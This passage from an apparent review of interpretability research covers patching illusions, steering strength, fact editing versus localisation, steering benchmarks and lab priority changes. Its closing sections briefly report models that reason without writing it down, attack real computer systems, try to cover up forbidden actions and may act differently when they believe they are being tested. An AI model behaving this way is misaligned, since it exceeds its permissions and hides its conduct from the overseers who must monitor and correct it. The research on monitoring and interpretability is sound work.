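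Wu and colleagues' other objection concerns GPT-2. They consider a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and their own work on another task reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how far the patch shifts the model's preference between answers, because several components usually share a signal and three shifts of this size would switch the answer. Whether the patch is called an illusion matters little for control if it works, but it matters a great deal for localisation, because a successful patch may not show what the model does when unpatched. Most of the directions in the comparison of nine cases are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such illusions less likely.

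### Strong pushes leave the normal range

The approximation α(g·d) holds only for small pushes. A large push can activate later components that ordinary text never activates, and this may have happened in the published steering with the unknown-name feature.

Adding a strong steering vector also weakens everything else in the stream. Each block rescales the stream to a standard length before using it. If researchers add a vector twice as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the sum is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original. After rescaling, the original content has about 45% of its former strength. The steering that made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question used vectors of about this relative length, so some of the strange replies at high strengths may come from this weakening.

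Comparisons between interventions also depend on how their strengths are matched. Researchers often compare a chosen direction with a random one of equal length, but directions of equal length can differ in how strongly they affect the model. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a patch meant to switch Llama 3.1 8B between "is" and "are". Both versions used the same SAE features, with different coefficients. When their total lengths were equal, the second version missed 11 of the 175 switches that the first produced, and made one that the first did not. When their effects on the model's whole next-word distribution were equal, the two versions agreed on all 304 inputs. That distribution includes "is" and "are", so the agreement is partly a result of the matching itself. On a small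 set of sentences about gender, matching lengths separately at each token worked best.

### Whether a fact's location predicts where to edit it

These causes explain how localisation can fail to guide control. To measure how often it does, researchers have to compare the two on many cases. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, did this for facts. For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used causal tracing to find the layers that mattered most for recalling it. They then edited the feed-forward weights of one layer at a time, so that the model would, for example, place a Spanish university in Sweden. They measured success by

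rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

Tracing effects were almost no help in predicting whether an edit would succeed. If facts were easiest to change where the model stores them, edits would have worked best at the layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

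The editing method scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% may mostly reflect the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

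They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues argue more specifically that changing a weight matrix in this way is nearly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

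The result also weakens a common argument for localisation, in which researchers change a component and treat the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation that they found the right one. If edits succeed almost anywhere, success at the chosen place is poor evidence that the place is special. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is useless. It helped to show that feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token matter for recalling facts, and the editing method works better at that token than at others. Their tests cover short English statements and two older models.

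### Steering compared with simply asking

For a developer, it also matters whether steering is better than simpler methods. *AxBench* (2025) compares methods for making a model work a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and combines the ratings as

overall rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

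An answer that scores zero on any criterion gets zero overall, so a method cannot score well by forcing in the concept if the answer stops making sense. SAE steering did worse than several simple methods, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that SAE steering did badly in *AxBench* largely because of poor labels and settings. *AxBench* used existing feature labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features in Gemma 2 9B with tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several sites, SAE steering then came close to the published score for fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. It still did worse than prompting, although the paper's title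 says SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The comparison with fine-tuning is inexact because the published score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting scores also rose with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Ratings for concept inclusion alone also rose, nearly to the level of prompting, so better features probably account for part of the gain.

Surprisingly, the features steered the model almost as well when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the step that tested the features' effect on the output. The features that detected a concept here could mostly also be used to control it, perhaps because the concepts were topics. A feature that is active on posts about baseball can plausibly make words about baseball more likely, but no comparable set of words makes an answer true. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider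 it less useful in products than in research.

### A small trial dose

Developers could also test a direction gently before relying on it. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, asked what best forecasts whether a direction will work. They took 3,000 questions from nine public datasets and computed several directions for each one in Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model. They measured the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one:

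m = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

A push counted as clean if it moved this preference further than 95% of random directions did, without similar damage to related knowledge or general abilities. Even the best kind of direction gave a clean effect at one or more strengths in only 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions.

The researchers then tried to predict the effects at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. One set of predictors measured properties of the direction without applying it, such as how well it separated correct statements from incorrect ones. Another set came from a trial at a strength of 0.1. The table gives AUROCs for questions that the researchers had not used to build the predictions.

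| Forecast | Clues | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3.5 2B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean effect | Basic facts about the question and method | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Clean effect | The same, plus localisation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Clean effect | The same, plus the trial dose | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Damage to related knowledge | Basic facts about the question and method | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
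| Damage to related knowledge | The same, plus localisation | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Damage to related knowledge | The same, plus the trial dose | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Localisation added almost nothing, while the trial dose helped a great deal, especially in forecasting damage. This is expected because δ and g differ. How well a direction separates two groups depends on δ, whereas the trial dose, a small push, measures g·d directly.

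Jing and colleagues used the forecasts to choose a steering strength, or no steering, for another 100 questions. Compared with a fixed strength, this reduced damage to related knowledge from 6.0% to 1.8% when suppressing an answer and from 5.2% to 2.2% when strengthening one. But the method applied no steering in about 40% of cases, and for strengthening answers it was not significantly better than never steering.

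Predicting from the trial dose is also relatively easy, because the trial measures the same effects at a lower strength. The trial saves developers from testing every strength, but they still have to intervene in the model. All these results concern the models' preferences between two given answers. When the models wrote freely, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

### How laboratories have responded

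In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in requests unlike those used for training. The probes also needed little compute, and the team said it would give basic SAE research a lower priority for now. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match SAEs on tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

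By December 2025, the DeepMind team had shifted its wider aims from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and judging progress by measured results (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The probes for Gemini are an example. Joshi and colleagues consider this approach reasonable but incomplete, because developers cannot tell from success on a test task when the method will keep working elsewhere. They argue that causal analysis can help developers determine this.

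Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work in terms of interpretable parts. Over the past year it has given more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change mostly to new needs rather than failed experiments. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working out answers without writing down its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know why.

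Being unable to control a behaviour is less of a problem for monitoring of this kind, because a monitor only has to predict misbehaviour on new inputs. Investigating an incident is more demanding. To show that a model attacked a system because it believed it was in a test, for example, investigators would need evidence that it would have acted differently on that occasion without that belief. Joshi and colleagues think such claims are largely impossible to verify with current methods, except under controlled conditions.
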